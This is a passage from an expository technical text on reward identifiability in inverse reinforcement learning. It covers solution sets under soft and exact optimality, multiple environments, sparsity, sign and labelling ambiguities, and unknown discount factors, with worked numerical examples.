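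**Rewards that do not depend on the action.** Many machine-learning papers assume that the reward depends only on the state. This imposes the linear equations r(s,a) = r(s,b) for every pair of actions. Cao and colleagues prove that if any such reward fits, it is unique up to a constant exactly when every function of the next state that has the same expected value under all actions is constant. For deterministic transitions, they show that this means chains of links must connect all the states, where two states are linked if different actions can lead to them from a common starting state.

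The data can also refute the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. In the bus example, the two actions have equal rewards at high mileage only if L = H, and at low mileage only if L is about 4.88 below H, so no state-only reward fits.

**Bounds and monotonicity.** If two reward functions both lie between −1 and 1, or both rise with demand, so does any average of them. Such restrictions rarely leave a single solution, but they can narrow the set enough to be useful. Kalouptsidi and colleagues apply them to a study by Das, Roberts and Tybout, which compared subsidies for exporters and found that subsidies to export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidies to entry costs the lowest. That ranking holds under weaker restrictions than the original ones, but it depends on assuming that scrap values are the same in every state. Without this assumption, entry subsidies could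 give the highest return.

Because the equations and inequalities are linear, standard software can check whether any reward satisfies them all for a given discount factor. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) notes that this is a linear feasibility problem.

Some natural assumptions are not convex. For example, if each state is either a goal worth 1 or a non-goal worth 0, the average of two permitted rewards may contain a state worth 0.5, which the assumption rules out, so the argument above does not apply.

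### Exact maximisation

For agents that maximise exactly, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave the first description of all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. In modern terms, these are the rewards for which no action has a positive advantage, where an action's advantage is its Q-value minus the value of following the observed policy. For a fixed policy, the advantage is linear in the reward. These rewards are therefore defined by linear inequalities, one for each state-action pair, so they form a convex set.

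This set is also a cone, meaning that multiplying a member by any positive number gives another member. Scaling every reward this way scales every advantage by the same number and changes no signs. A constant reward makes all advantages zero, so every cone of this kind contains all the constant rewards, including the reward that is zero everywhere.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an explicit form of the solutions for problems with a finite horizon. With an infinite horizon and a discount factor, the corresponding form is

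r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)|s,a] − A(s,a),

where V is any function, A is zero for the actions the agent uses, and A can be any non-negative number for the others. In the soft-optimal case, the known quantity σ log π(a|s) takes the place of −A(s,a). Under exact maximisation, the size of each A is a further unknown. Metelli and colleagues note that only whether the agent ever takes an action matters, and not how often.

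Suppose the superintendent always maintains the engine at low mileage and replaces it at high mileage, and the observer knows that these choices cost 1 and 5, respectively. The values are then L = −22.41 and H = −25.17. For the observed policy to be optimal, replacing the engine at low mileage must cost at least 2.24, and maintaining it at high mileage must cost at least 2.52. Any larger costs fit equally well. With the soft-optimal policy, the same kind of information determined both maintenance costs exactly.

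Convex restrictions can shrink the cone, but the same four steps show that they cannot leave two separate points. They can also make the remaining set very sensitive to errors. Metelli and colleagues describe a choice between two actions, each of which leads to one of two later states. One action leads to either state with probability ½. The other, which the expert takes, leads to the first state with probability slightly above ½. If the reward depends only on the state, this choice implies that the first state has at least as high a reward as the second. If the observer estimates that probability as slightly below ½, the inequality reverses. Rewards in this example lie between −1 and 1, and an arbitrarily small error in the transitions moves the set of solutions by a fixed distance.

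The set stays convex even when the agent is not optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far they fall short of optimal behaviour. Each limit is a linear constraint on the reward. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that satisfy all the constraints, and the paper characterises exactly when it makes the set strictly smaller.

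### Several known environments

An observer can also reduce the ambiguity by watching agents with the same reward in different environments or with different discount factors. Each case has its own solution set, and the true reward must lie in all of them. Since these sets are affine spaces with a point in common, their intersection is also affine. Adding more cases can therefore lower the dimension of the intersection but cannot leave several isolated points.

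How much an environment narrows down the reward depends on its layout. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids that have the same two features but arrange their cells differently. Every reward compatible with unlimited feedback in the first grid is also compatible with unlimited feedback in the second, but the reverse is not true. A reward learned in the first grid therefore also works in the second, while one learned only in the second can fail in the first.

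Cao and colleagues give a condition under which two soft-optimal agents are enough. Write V₁ and V₂ for the agents' value functions. Both versions of the formula must give the same reward, so

σ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)|s,a] = σ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)|s,a],

where E₁ and E₂ average over the next states in the two environments. These are |S| × |A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if a function w₁ and a function w₂ can produce the same shaping term in both environments only when at least one of them is constant. For such a pair, either no common reward exists or the observer recovers it up to an added constant.

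Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a rank calculation. Let Pₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a in the first environment, P*ₐ the same matrix in the second, and I the identity matrix. Each action gives a block with I − γ₁Pₐ and I − γ₂P*ₐ side by side, and the blocks for all the actions are stacked into one matrix. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where the subtracted 1 corresponds to the constant. With three experts, a similar matrix must have rank 3|S| − 1.

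Two agents in the same environment with different known discount factors are often enough. Suppose a change to the reward is invisible in both records. It must then be a shaping term for both agents, with potentials h and g:

h(s) − γ₁E[h(s′)|s,a] = g(s) − γ₂E[g(s′)|s,a].

Since h(s) and g(s) do not depend on the action, the expected value of γ₁h(s′) − γ₂g(s′) cannot depend on it either. If only constants have that property, γ₁h − γ₂g is constant. By the equation, h − g is then constant too, and because γ₁ and γ₂ differ, h and g must both be constant. Rolland and colleagues point out that this condition on the actions is equivalent to the one that identifies a state-only reward from a single agent. In the one-dimensional linear-quadratic problems that Cao and colleagues study, two different discount factors always suffice.

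The bus example satisfies the condition. Suppose a second superintendent faces the same costs of 2.08, 3.55 and 5 but has a discount factor of 0.5. Under the soft Bellman equation, she replaces engines with probability 0.07 at low mileage and 0.33 at high mileage. The log-policy reward predicts 0.1 and 0.5 for both superintendents, so it doesn't fit her record. The only costs that fit both records are the true costs and versions of them that differ by a constant.

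Sometimes no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. Suppose part of the state is exogenous, meaning that the agent cannot influence it, as with the weather. Adding a bonus for sunny days to every action's reward then changes no decision in any environment where the agent has no control over the weather. Rolland and colleagues prove that with such a variable, the reward is not identified even up to a constant, however many experts are observed. The alternative rewards still form a continuum, since the bonus can be any size.

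Such a bonus does not affect many predictions, because it would not change decisions in a new environment either, as long as the agent still cannot control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a separate condition for transfer. When it holds, any reward compatible with two experts leads to an optimal policy in a third environment.

If the agent maximises exactly, the rewards consistent with its behaviour in each environment form a cone, and the intersection of these cones is also a cone. The scale of the reward therefore stays unknown however many environments the observer sees. Cao and colleagues contrast their result with work by Amin and Singh, who let the observer choose suitable environments and recover a state-only reward up to scale and an added constant.

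These rank conditions assume exact knowledge, and a pair of environments can satisfy them even when the reward is very sensitive to estimation errors, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example. Cao and colleagues recommend checking how well conditioned the linear system is, using the ratio of its largest singular value to its second smallest, since the smallest is always zero because of the constant. Rolland and colleagues note that errors in the estimated transition matrices can also change the rank itself, so a rank test on those matrices may give the wrong result.

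### A finite horizon

A single agent can serve the same purpose as several if it has a finite horizon. Suppose the agent acts for T periods with the same reward function in every period. Because no rewards follow the last period, its choices then depend only on immediate rewards, while its earlier choices also depend on later rewards. The observer therefore sees a different policy in each period for the same reward function, and each policy adds linear equations.

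Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two degrees of success, and Shehab and colleagues add one in between:

- Under weak identifiability, the observer can recover the total discounted reward of every trajectory, up to a constant that may differ between starting states.
- Under almost-strong identifiability, one constant covers all trajectories and starting states.
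- Under strong identifiability, the observer can recover the reward of each state-action pair, up to a single constant.

With deterministic transitions and one starting state, a soft-optimal agent follows each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. We can therefore recover the total rewards up to a constant by taking the logarithms of these probabilities, which is weak identifiability. Weak identifiability can fail when transitions are random. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent's actions don't affect the next state, as in the two-state environment described earlier.

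The observer needs enough variety in the trajectories to recover individual rewards from their totals. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues draw a graph with a point for each state-action pair and an arrow wherever one pair can follow another. Suppose the model is weakly identifiable and the agent can get from any pair to any other. Then the model is strongly identifiable for all sufficiently long horizons if and only if the graph is aperiodic, meaning that no integer greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle.

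Periodicity can prevent the reward from being identified. Suppose the agent alternates between day states and night states. Adding c to every daytime reward and subtracting c/γ from every night-time reward does not change its choices, because each subtraction cancels the addition one period earlier. An option to stay in the same state breaks the alternation, so Kim, Shiragur and colleagues advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to design the maze so that the mouse can stay put.

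Shehab and colleagues drop the requirement that transitions be deterministic. They show that the rewards consistent with a finite-horizon policy consist of any one solution plus a linear subspace, which one can compute from the transitions and the horizon. The model is strongly identifiable exactly when this subspace contains only the constants, and checking this takes polynomial time. In one test, an agent moves on a 5-by-5 grid for 15 periods. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent goes to a random neighbouring cell or stays where it is. This model is strongly identifiable, but it no longer is if the agent cannot stay in its cell, because the agent then alternates between dark and light cells, as if on a chessboard.

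### Counting rewards after removing shaping

Infinitely many unrestricted rewards fit any given policy, because adding a constant to a reward does not change the policy. A claim that finitely many rewards fit must therefore mean finitely many after accounting for shaping. One can group each reward with all the rewards that shaping can turn it into and count the groups, or select one reward from each group using a rule such as a reference action. When the transitions, discount factor and temperature are known, exactly one group always fits a soft-optimal policy.

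*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one reward from the infinitely many that fit the data equally well, which gives an estimator a definite target. Getting a single answer from such a rule is not evidence that the agent has that reward rather than one of the others.

The groups depend on the discount factor. In the bus example, raising the potential at low mileage by 1 changes the four rewards in the table by 0.55, 0.1, 0 and −0.9 when γ is 0.9, but by 0.75, 0.5, 0 and −0.5 when γ is 0.5. An observer who does not know γ therefore does not know which changes count as shaping. Fixing the reward of a reference action avoids this problem because it leaves exactly one reward for each value of γ.

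## Simple cases with a finite number of rewards

Isolated solutions can arise when an assumption allows two rewards but excludes the weighted averages of them. Convex restrictions never do this. A problem with one state and two actions is enough to show several ways it happens.

Suppose an agent with temperature 1 chooses repeatedly between the two actions, and unlimited observation shows that it picks the first one 60 per cent of the time. Both actions lead back to the same state, so the future adds the same amount to both Q-values and does not affect the choice. The first action's reward must therefore exceed the second's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, whatever the discount factor. If c is the reward of the second action, the rewards that fit are

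(0.405 + c, c),

where c can be any number. In the plane of the two rewards, they form a straight line.

### A reward of fixed length

Suppose the observer requires the reward vector to have length 1, so that the squares of the two rewards add to 1. The rewards of length 1 form a circle, and the line crosses it twice. Substituting the formula above gives 2c² + 0.811c − 0.836 = 0, whose roots are 0.475 and −0.880. The two solutions are about (0.880, 0.475) and (−0.475, −0.880). Their average, (0.203, −0.203), also fits the behaviour, but its length is only 0.287.

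The set of permitted rewards is not convex because the observer requires a length of exactly 1. If the observer required a length of at most 1, the permitted rewards would fill a disc, and every reward on the segment between the two solutions would also qualify. There is no solution if the required length is below 0.287, one if it equals 0.287, and two if it is greater.

The two solutions differ by a constant of 1.355, so they predict the same behaviour as long as the agent has the same two actions. They predict different behaviour when the agent gets a new option with a known reward. If a third action has zero reward and leads back to the same state, an agent with rewards (0.880, 0.475) takes it 20 per cent of the time, and one with rewards (−0.475, −0.880) takes it 49 per cent of the time. Fixing the length of the reward vector is a substantive assumption rather than a choice of units,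 because the temperature already sets the unit of reward.

If the temperature is unknown, we need something else to set the unit of reward. In the games that *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) studies, for example, a careful player with little at stake looks the same as an erratic player with a lot at stake. Requiring the reward vector to have length 1 fixes the scale, but a continuum of rewards still fits. In the two-action example, these are all the points on the circle where the first reward exceeds the second, each of which fits for some temperature.

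Getting exactly two points also depends on having only one state. With |S| states, the solutions form a flat set of |S| dimensions, and fixing the length of the reward removes only one dimension. In the bus example, which has two states, the rewards of length 5 that fit the superintendent's policy form a circle. Dropping convexity makes isolated solutions possible, but only if there are enough restrictions to remove the remaining dimensions.

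### The fewest nonzero rewards

An observer who believes that most actions have no reward of their own may look for the sparsest solution, the one with the fewest nonzero entries. In the two-action example, (0, 0) does not fit because it predicts that the agent picks each action half of the time. Two rewards with one nonzero entry fit: (0.405, 0), where the agent likes the first action, and (0, −0.405), where it dislikes the second. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) illustrates the same ambiguity with an agent that moves from A to B and may like B or dislike A.

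Sparsity is not a convex requirement, because the average of the two solutions is again (0.203, −0.203), which has two nonzero entries. The two solutions also imply different behaviour if the agent is given a third action with a reward of zero. It would take that action 29 per cent of the time under (0.405, 0) and 37.5 per cent of the time under (0, −0.405).

Unlike a fixed length, sparsity leaves finitely many solutions for any number of states, provided that the policy is soft-optimal and the observer knows everything except the reward. The proof uses the fact that the solutions form an affine space:

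1. Let k be the smallest number of nonzero entries in any solution. Suppose two different solutions, r and r*, both have k nonzero entries, in the same positions.
2. The solution set contains the whole line r + t(r* − r), where t can be any number. Everywhere on this line, the entries outside those k positions are zero.
3. The two solutions differ in at least one position i. Along the line, entry i changes at a constant rate, so it reaches zero, at t = rᵢ/(rᵢ − r*ᵢ).
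4. The reward at that point is a solution with at most k − 1 nonzero entries, which contradicts the choice of k.

Each choice of k positions therefore allows at most one sparsest solution. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) ways to choose k positions from n state-action pairs, so there are at most that many sparsest solutions, and all of them are isolated.

The bus example reaches the bound. It has four state-action pairs, no solution has fewer than two nonzero entries, and each of the six ways to place two nonzero entries gives a solution. In one solution, both actions have zero reward at high mileage, while at low mileage the reward is 0.59 for maintenance and −1.61 for replacement. In another, the reward is 9.44 for maintenance at low mileage, −14.48 for replacement at high mileage, and zero for the other two pairs. Both reproduce the superintendent's behaviour exactly, but they give different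 forecasts if the bus moves to a harder route, where a low-mileage bus always has high mileage after a month of ordinary maintenance. Solving the soft Bellman equation again for this route shows that he would still replace half of the high-mileage engines under the first reward, but 0.4 per cent of them under the second. The two rewards are equally sparse, so a preference for sparse rewards gives no reason to choose either forecast.

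Step 3 may need a value of t below 0 or above 1, so the proof requires the whole line through the two solutions, not just the segment between them. The proof therefore does not extend to exact maximisation. For example, if an agent always takes the first action, and the observer knows that this action is worth at least 1, then (x, 0) is a sparsest solution for every x ≥ 1.

Finding the sparsest solution of a set of linear equations is hard in general, so a common substitute is to minimise the sum of the absolute values of the entries. This sum is a convex function, so its minimisers form a convex set. In the two-action example, the sparsest rewards are (0.405, 0) and (0, −0.405). The sum equals 0.405 at both of them and at every reward on the segment between them, so the substitute has infinitely many solutions instead of two.

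Shehab, Tercan and Ozay use "sparsity" in a different sense, to mean few changes in the reward over time. They study an agent with a finite horizon and look for the sequence of rewards that explains its policy with the fewest changes. Any difference between the rewards in consecutive periods counts as one change, however many entries differ, and the rewards need not contain any zeros. They prove that a simple algorithm solves this problem exactly in polynomial time. It works backwards from the last period, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy within it, and then starts a new interval. A constant reward that explains an interval also explains every part of it, so ending an interval early never reduces the total number of changes.

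In their test, an agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid for 50 periods and its reward changed five times. The algorithm found all five changes when given the exact policy, and also when given eight million recorded trajectories. With 200,000 trajectories, it found only about one on average, because a simpler explanation still fit the noisier estimate of the policy.

Requiring the fewest reward changes can still leave infinitely many rewards. Suppose our two-action agent picks the first action 60 per cent of the time in early periods and 70 per cent of the time later. A single change from (0.405 + c, c) to (0.847 + d, d) explains this, but c and d can be any numbers. The earlier proof fails because a change disappears only if all the entries that differ become equal at the same point on the line. For a given set of times at which the reward changes, the solutions form a flat set. The full solution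 set therefore consists of finitely many flat pieces, each of which may contain a continuum of rewards.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay also consider rewards built from an unknown set of features whose weights vary over time. They want to use as few features as possible, which means minimising the rank of the matrix whose columns are the rewards in each period. Rank is not convex, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. They point out that even a known reward matrix has infinitely many decompositions into features and weights, since one can mix the features and adjust the weights to compensate. All of these decompositions give the same rewards, so the ambiguity is only in how the rewards are described.

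### A demonstrator who may be minimising

Now suppose the observer knows that the second action's reward is zero but does not know whether the agent is maximising or minimising. A soft minimiser prefers low rewards just as a soft maximiser prefers high ones. The agent's reward is (0.405, 0) if it is maximising and (−0.405, 0) if it is minimising.

The same holds for any number of states, because minimising r is the same as maximising −r. If the reference action's reward is zero everywhere, exactly two combinations of decision rule and reward fit the policy, unless the reward is zero for every action. Convexity fails because the decision rule has only two possible values. The midpoint of the two rewards is (0, 0), which predicts the wrong behaviour under both rules.

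If the agent keeps the same decision rule, a maximiser of r and a minimiser of −r behave identically in every environment, so further observation cannot distinguish them, even with new transitions or actions. The difference still matters, because a machine built to serve the agent would try to bring about the first action under one solution and prevent it under the other.

Some sign reversals in statistical models are harmless. A factor model explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, and reversing the sign of a factor along with all of its effects leaves the model's predictions unchanged. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analyzers with an Unknown Number of Components* (2017) shows that this sign ambiguity remains after an algorithm has sorted out the order of the components. Scoring a hidden trait as shyness or as outgoingness is only a convention, but reversing the sign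 of a reward changes whether an outcome is good or bad for the agent.

Most researchers exclude minimisers without comment by writing the softmax formula with a positive σ. This assumption is reasonable for people, who presumably do not try to make their own lives worse, but no record of behaviour can support it. Allowing a wider range of decision rules leaves far more than two possibilities.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the extreme case. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is any function that turns rewards into policies and so includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. A pair fits if applying the planner to the reward gives the observed policy. They prove that every reward belongs to some pair that fits, by choosing a planner that ignores the reward and always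 returns the observed policy. Their rewards lie between −1 and 1, so with two actions the possible rewards fill a square, and none of them is isolated.

A preference for simple explanations does not rule out such contrived planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that contrived pairs are among the simplest that fit the policy. One such pair combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that looks only at the immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Any pair that fits can reproduce the policy, so it cannot be much simpler than the policy, and these contrived pairs can be built from the policy with only a few extra instructions.

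A preference for simplicity does not rule out the sign reversal either. Negating the reward and having the planner undo the negation takes very little extra code, so for every plausible account of a person there is one of similar complexity with the opposite reward.

These results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short, and the results fail in some strange languages that one can invent. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account of human rationality is more complex than the contrived pairs. They argue that such an account must specify the size of each bias in each situation, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. The theorem about planners does not depend on this conjecture.

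Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of opposite rewards that requires no contrived planner. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead. Alternatively, she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better cards. In this hand, the two rewards are exact negatives, and Alice is rational under both but estimates her chances differently. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would therefore help distinguish the two rewards, although Armstrong and Mindermann stress that people who interpret such evidence already rely on many assumptions about one another.

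Sometimes an observer knows only that the demonstrator uses one of m decision rules. If the reference action's reward is known and each rule assigns one reward to the observed policy, at most m rewards remain. For instance, an observer who knows only that the temperature is either 1 or 2 is left with (0.405, 0) and (0.811, 0). In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how much ambiguity remains under each of the field's most common decision rules. They also give exact conditions for how far a real demonstrator can depart from each rule before the inference goes wrong.

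### Several types of demonstrator

A record of behaviour often combines many people with different rewards. Suppose that half of them take the first action 90 per cent of the time and the other half take it 30 per cent of the time, which again gives 60 per cent overall. If the second action has reward zero, the first has reward log 9, or 2.197, for one group and log(3/7), or −0.847, for the other. With a long record for each person, the observer can see both rates. But the data do not determine which group is type 1, so the list of type rewards can be either (2.197, −0.847) or (−0.847, 2.197).

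With K types whose rewards all differ, there are K! such lists, and each is isolated. The set of these lists is not convex. Averaging the two lists above gives both types a reward of 0.675, which wrongly implies that everyone takes the first action 66 per cent of the time. Convexity fails because renumbering the types changes the list but not the behaviour the model predicts, just as permuting the hidden units of a neural network changes its list of weights but not its output.

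These solutions differ only in how the types are numbered. According to *Introduction to finite mixtures* (2017), we can therefore draw conclusions only about the collection of types and their shares, such as the number of distinct types or the share of the type with the largest variance, and not about "type 1" itself. The labels still complicate computation, because each numbering gives the posterior distribution another equivalent peak. According to *Folded Transport MCMC* (2026), a sampling algorithm is not guaranteed to move adequately between these peaks.

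An analysis of the 1997 Irish presidential election in *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) shows why the labels rarely matter. In a poll, 1,083 people ranked some or all of the five candidates. The model treats each ranking as a sequence of softmax choices, first among all the candidates and then among those left, and the best-fitting version has four voting blocs. The blocs can be numbered in 24 ways, but the numbering doesn't affect how the analysis describes them, because it describes them by their preferences. For example, it calls one bloc conservative because of its strong support for Mary McAleese and Rosemary Scallon.

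The types can also be goals of a single agent. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) assumes that each step of a demonstration comes from a soft-optimal policy for one of K reward functions, and uses what the agent observes to estimate which one. Swapping two of these reward functions, together with the rule for when each applies, again changes only their labels. The labels matter when they refer to something outside the model. For Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa, for example, it mattered which of several statistically identified shocks was monetary policy.

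If the data determine the collection of types, relabelling is the only ambiguity. This requires more than one choice per person. Suppose each person makes a single anonymous choice, and 60 per cent pick the first action. Everyone may be the same, with a 60 per cent chance of choosing the first action, or 60 per cent of people may always choose the first action and the rest always the second. Or 20 per cent may always choose the first action while the rest have no preference and choose at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that such data determine only the overall rate, which is consistent with a continuum of explanations.

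Repeated choices by the same person show how much of the disagreement comes from differences between people. In our example, two choices by different people disagree 48 per cent of the time. Two choices by the same person also disagree 48 per cent of the time if everyone is alike, but only 30 per cent of the time if the population consists of the 90 per cent and 30 per cent groups. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between these two rates exactly measures the persistent differences between people.

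Two choices per person are still not enough to determine two types of unknown size. A population in which 69 per cent of people take the first action with probability 0.8, and 31 per cent with probability 0.15, gives the same results for pairs of choices as the half-and-half population. A third choice distinguishes the two populations, because the chance of taking the first action three times in a row is 35.6 per cent in this population and 37.8 per cent in the half-and-half one. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) cites the general rule, proved by Teicher in 1963, that the observer needs at least 2K − 1 choices per person to identify K types making the same two-way choice. With fewer choices, the solutions can form a continuum, and counting relabellings misses most of the ambiguity.

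Richer choices can replace some of the repetition. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews results for populations in which each person ranks all n options by successive softmax choices. The rankings cannot determine the types if there are (n + 1)/2 or more of them. With at least six options and few enough types, the rankings determine the types up to relabelling for almost all parameter values, but not necessarily for every one.

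Single choices can mislead even an observer who needs only the average reward and not the whole collection of types. If 80 per cent of people take the first action 75 per cent of the time and the others take it only 0.1 per cent of the time, the overall rate is about 60 per cent. Yet the average reward of the first action is 0.50 below that of the second. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study this problem for users who compare AI models. They assume that everyone's rewards are on a common, bounded scale and that the temperature is known. Ranking the models by average reward requires each user to make repeated comparisons for a given task, and the number required grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two averages. They prove that no method can improve on this growth rate. The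 observer can rank the models without working out which types of user exist.

### A finite list of goals

Sometimes the observer starts with a list of possible rewards. For example, a traveller may be heading for one of five gates, each corresponding to one reward function. The list is not convex because it contains the candidates but not the averages between them.

Every candidate on a finite list is isolated, because there is a smallest distance between any two of them. Local identification therefore holds automatically, even if the agent's actions have no connection with its reward. Rothenberg's test does not apply, because one cannot differentiate with respect to a position on a list. It is more useful to check whether any two candidates imply the same policy, which the observer can do by solving for each candidate's policy and comparing them.

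Suppose the list for the two-action agent is (0.405, 0), (0, −0.405) and (1, 0). The last predicts that the agent picks the first action 73 per cent of the time, so the data rule it out, but the other two fit equally well. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026), an observer sees a soft-optimal demonstration and calculates the probability of each possible reward, starting from a uniform prior. In our example, this observer would end up giving each of the two remaining candidates a probability of one half, however long the record. These two differ in substance because they make different predictions about new options, but a list could also contain tied entries that describe the same goal in different words and make the same predictions.

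A list of rewards may also be a coarse sample from a continuum. If the observer considers the rewards (0.405 + c, c) for c from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, all 21 candidates fit. With steps of 0.01, all 201 fit. Each is isolated on its list, but the number of candidates depends on the spacing the observer chose. To check whether the problem itself has finitely many solutions, the observer can use smaller steps. The number of candidates that fit will keep growing if they are sampled from a continuum and stay the same if they are isolated solutions.

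## An unknown discount factor: finitely many pairs of discount factor and reward

Isolated solutions can arise when the observer does not know the agent's discount factor, even if every assumption about the reward is convex. For a given discount factor, the rewards that fit a soft-optimal policy form a flat set. This set shifts and tilts as the discount factor changes, so two pairs of discount factor and reward can both fit the policy even if their average does not.

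Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming a discount factor. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values. Estimating it requires an assumption beyond the observed behaviour.

### Every discount factor has a reward that fits

Suppose the observer knows the policy, the transitions, the temperature (set to 1 throughout) and the reward of a reference action. Then exactly one reward fits the policy for each discount factor, so the observer cannot rule out any discount factor. Rust stated this result in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar developed it in 2002.

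The bus example shows what the observer is left with. The superintendent replaces 10 per cent of low-mileage engines and half of high-mileage engines, and each replacement costs 5. Solving for the maintenance costs with γ left open gives

- 2.80 − 0.80γ at low mileage, and
- 5.00 − 1.61γ at high mileage.

These costs are 2.08 and 3.55 at γ = 0.9, as found earlier, 2.40 and 4.20 at γ = 0.5, and 2.80 and 5.00 at γ = 0. A superintendent who ignores the future replaces half of the high-mileage engines only if both actions cost the same that month. One who looks ahead also values the new engine's later benefits, so he replaces half only if maintenance is cheaper that month. One pair fits for each γ from 0 up to 1, so the pairs that fit form a continuum.

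Economists try to separate these explanations by looking for something that changes the agent's future but not its current reward. If the agent does not respond to such a change, it is roughly right to conclude that it ignores the future, but a stronger response does not always mean that it cares more about the future. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) describes both inferences as the intuition behind this approach.

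### An equation with one unknown

For example, in the data on American prescription drug insurance that Finkelstein and colleagues studied, patients paid 25 per cent of additional costs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost from there up to $5,726. A patient who ignores the future would cut back only once she reached $2,510, while one who looks ahead would cut back earlier if she expected to reach it before the end of the year.

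*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2019) expresses this idea as an exclusion restriction. A prescription is worth the same to the patient now at two spending levels within the 25 per cent range, but filling it affects what she pays later differently at each level. In general, the restriction is r(s₁,a) = r(s₂,a) for some action a and two states s₁ and s₂. The paper also allows the two actions to differ, or the two rewards to differ by a known amount.

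The restriction leads to an equation in which γ is the only unknown. Set the reward of the reference action to zero, write π₀(s) for its probability, and let m(s) = −log π₀(s). The derivation has four steps:

1. The value of a state is the Q of the reference action plus m(s), so V(s) = m(s) + γE[V(s′)|s, reference action].
2. Let P₀ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the reference action. Substituting the formula for V into itself repeatedly gives V = m + γP₀m + γ²P₀²m + …, which contains no unknown except γ.
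3. In each state, log[π(a|s)/π₀(s)] is the reward r(s,a) plus γ times the difference between the expected next value after action a and after the reference action.
4. Subtracting this equation at s₂ from the same equation at s₁ cancels the two equal rewards.

What remains is

log[π(a|s₁)/π₀(s₁)] − log[π(a|s₂)/π₀(s₂)] = γ d·(m + γP₀m + γ²P₀²m + …).

The left side measures how much more the agent favours action a in s₁ than in s₂. On the right, d has one entry for each possible next state. Each entry is the change in the probability of reaching that state from s₁ when the agent takes action a instead of the reference action, minus the same change from s₂.

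The discount factor γ multiplies the whole right side because the agent discounts the next state's value. It also appears inside V, because that value depends on how much the agent cares about later periods. The equation is therefore nonlinear in γ, and a low γ with a large difference in future values can produce the same behaviour as a high γ with a small difference.

For any γ that solves the equation, exactly one reward fits the policy, and this reward satisfies the exclusion restriction. We can therefore find all the pairs by finding all the solutions between 0 and 1. Setting the reference reward to zero does not affect these solutions as long as its true value is the same in every state, even if the observer does not know it. If the true value varies between states, the observer must know how it varies.

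### Two discount factors for the same behaviour

Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two actions, in which action 1 has the same reward in states 1 and 2:

| State | Probability of action 1 | Chances of states 1, 2, 3 after action 1 | Chances of states 1, 2, 3 after the reference action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.90, 0, 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 0, 0.90, 0.10 |
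| 3 | 0.10 | not needed | 0, 1, 0 |

The left side of the equation is −log(0.49/0.51), or 0.040. The right side has a simple form when one solves for V exactly, and the equation becomes

0.040 = γ[0.142/(1 + 0.1γ) − 0.0129/(1 − 0.9γ)].

The first term in the brackets comes from state 3, which has the lowest value. Action 1 raises the chance of going there from 10 to 50 per cent in state 1 and from 10 to 75 per cent in state 2, so it is relatively more attractive in state 1. The second term works in the opposite direction. State 1 is slightly more valuable than state 2, and action 1 makes an agent in state 1 much less likely to stay there. An impatient agent loses little by this, but a patient agent loses more because the reference action usually keeps the agent where it is, so the advantage of being in state 1 lasts for many periods.

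As γ rises from zero, the right side grows to about 0.069 near γ = 0.75 and then falls. It equals 0.040 at γ = 0.336 and again at γ = 0.948, which Abbring and Daljord round to 0.34 and 0.95. The difference in future values is 0.119 in the first solution, where the agent discounts it heavily, and 0.042 in the second, where the agent hardly discounts it. No further observation of this agent in this environment could distinguish the two solutions.

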